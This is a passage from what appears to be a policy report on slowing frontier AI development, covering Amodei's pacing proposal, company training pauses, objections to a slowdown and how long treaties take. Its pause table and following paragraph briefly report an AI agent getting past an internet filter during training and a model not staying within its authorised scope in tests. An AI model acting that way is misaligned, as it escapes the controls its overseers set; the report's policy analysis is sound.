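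The gap can close if institutions speed up or developers slow down. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* argued for slowing down in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the argument on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and hoped that a slowdown could provide "an extra year or two".

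Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but nobody promised to slow down alone. According to the news agency ANI, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

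The slowdown would have to be large. Suppose a dangerous capability is three doublings of the time horizon away, which is 12 months at the fast rate used throughout this report, one doubling every four months. To delay it by a year, developers would have to stretch the doubling time to eight months. A two-year delay would require a doubling time of 12 months, much longer than any METR has measured since 2019.

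Amodei also has a stake in the proposal. If every developer slowed at once, Anthropic would keep its place near the front, and companies trying to catch up would stay behind for longer. This is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the terms, though it doesn't refute his argument.

### What the companies have paused

Several companies held back some of their work that summer and autumn.

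| Company | Made public | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Meta | 15 September | Release of a Muse model | Not specified |
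| OpenAI | 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI | 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI describes the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got past an internet filter during training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

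These decisions show that companies can stop work within days, far faster than a government could order them to. But the companies stopped to fix particular faults, and they decided when to resume. Even if all progress stops, a two-week pause delays the time horizon by about a tenth of a doubling. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so either OpenAI's September pause was fairly short or the company had done much of the work on that model before it. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay.

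Anthropic had also weakened an earlier promise to pause. It revised its safety policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, would now stop developing a model that lacked adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Under this policy, Anthropic promises very little when a rival is close behind, and that is when Amodei wants the industry to act together.

### Objections and replies

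#### China would catch up

The main objection in Washington is that a slowdown would give China the lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that "we must stay ahead", and that American companies at the frontier are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives Beijing a reason to keep going too.

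The administration's own claims weaken this objection. In the same interview, Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If so, the United States could use a year or two of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead. But chips are only part of AI development, and nobody knows how long the lead in models is. If an American government overestimated that lead, it would repeat the mistake Nixon and Kissinger made about multiple warheads.

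A joint slowdown would avoid the problem if both sides could verify it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to talk to China about AI, but Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and these will not have improved the chances of a treaty.

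#### Nobody could enforce it

A company could announce a slowdown and keep improving models that outsiders never see. METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress partly because it included unreleased models. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help, since people inside a company can see its large training runs. They would help much less with Chinese developers unless Beijing admitted them too.

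Governments could also monitor data centres, which are large and use a great deal of power. A limit on computation would slow the largest training runs, but developers would still find ways to get more from each chip. Competitors who agree to hold back products may breach antitrust law, so coordination would probably need a government's approval even if every company wanted it.

#### People would lose the benefits

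Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations". A slowdown would have drawbacks. For example, if a better model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier, some patients would die waiting for it.

A slowdown at the frontier would lose only part of the value of AI, because existing models would stay in use. Companies are still learning to use them, and the gains take time to appear. The size of the loss depends on how many of the benefits need models that don't exist yet, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

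#### President Trump has refused

Trump has rejected a slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also implied that AI companies do not need to slow down together, pointing to the release Meta had delayed.

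Trump's position has moved, but only towards promises that leave the pace of AI development alone. He accepted an accord two weeks after dismissing guardrails, and in November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. Supporters can point to this shift and to an essay that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published on 22 November, urging researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to the essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development. However, even the leaders who signed the September declaration did not ask for a slowdown, as DCNews notes.

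### What would fit into an extra year or two

The next table compares the extra time with the time earlier work took. Treaty times run from the start of talks to entry into force.

| Process | Months | Fits into 12 | Fits into 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | about 12 | Just | Yes |
| First IPCC cycle | 21 | No | Yes |
| New START | 21 | No | Yes |
| SALT I | about 34 | No | No |
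| From ChatGPT's release to enforcement of the EU's rules on such models | 44 | No | No |
| Sixth IPCC cycle | 89 | No | No |
| START I | 149 | No | No |

Two years would be enough to produce a first international assessment that governments accepted, or to negotiate a treaty whose inspection rules already existed, but not to negotiate one that had to invent those rules, as START I did. A slowdown would add to the time governments already had, so if they had a year without it, two extra years would give them three, just enough to negotiate an agreement like SALT I.

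Governments could easily waste much of the time a slowdown would give them. Preparations alone took 17 to 34 months for SALT, the sixth IPCC cycle and the UN panel on AI. If a slowdown began before governments had agreed who would negotiate and about what, it could end before the talks opened.

The most useful preparation would therefore be work that doesn't require an agreement to slow AI development. The United States and China could each require their AI companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo suggests, and test the incident channel with a made-up incident. Evaluators from both countries could try the same tests on a few models. Bessent has already said he expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would give the evaluators a common standard.

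Verification takes longer to prepare. Inspectors would need a way to confirm how much computation a data centre had used without seeing a company's secrets, and would have to practise it on real sites. Governments would also need to decide beforehand whether a slowdown restricts training computation, the release of new models, or the use of AI in AI research. Each restriction would let different work continue.

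Someone must also decide when the slowdown ends. If it ends on a fixed date, a government that dislikes the talks can wait until then. If it ends only when the parties agree on a treaty, a single opponent could prolong it indefinitely, and companies would have good reason not to join. A fixed period that the parties could extend by a large majority would reduce both dangers. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties change its limits in a similar way. The parties to the slowdown would have to agree on the voting rule before it began.
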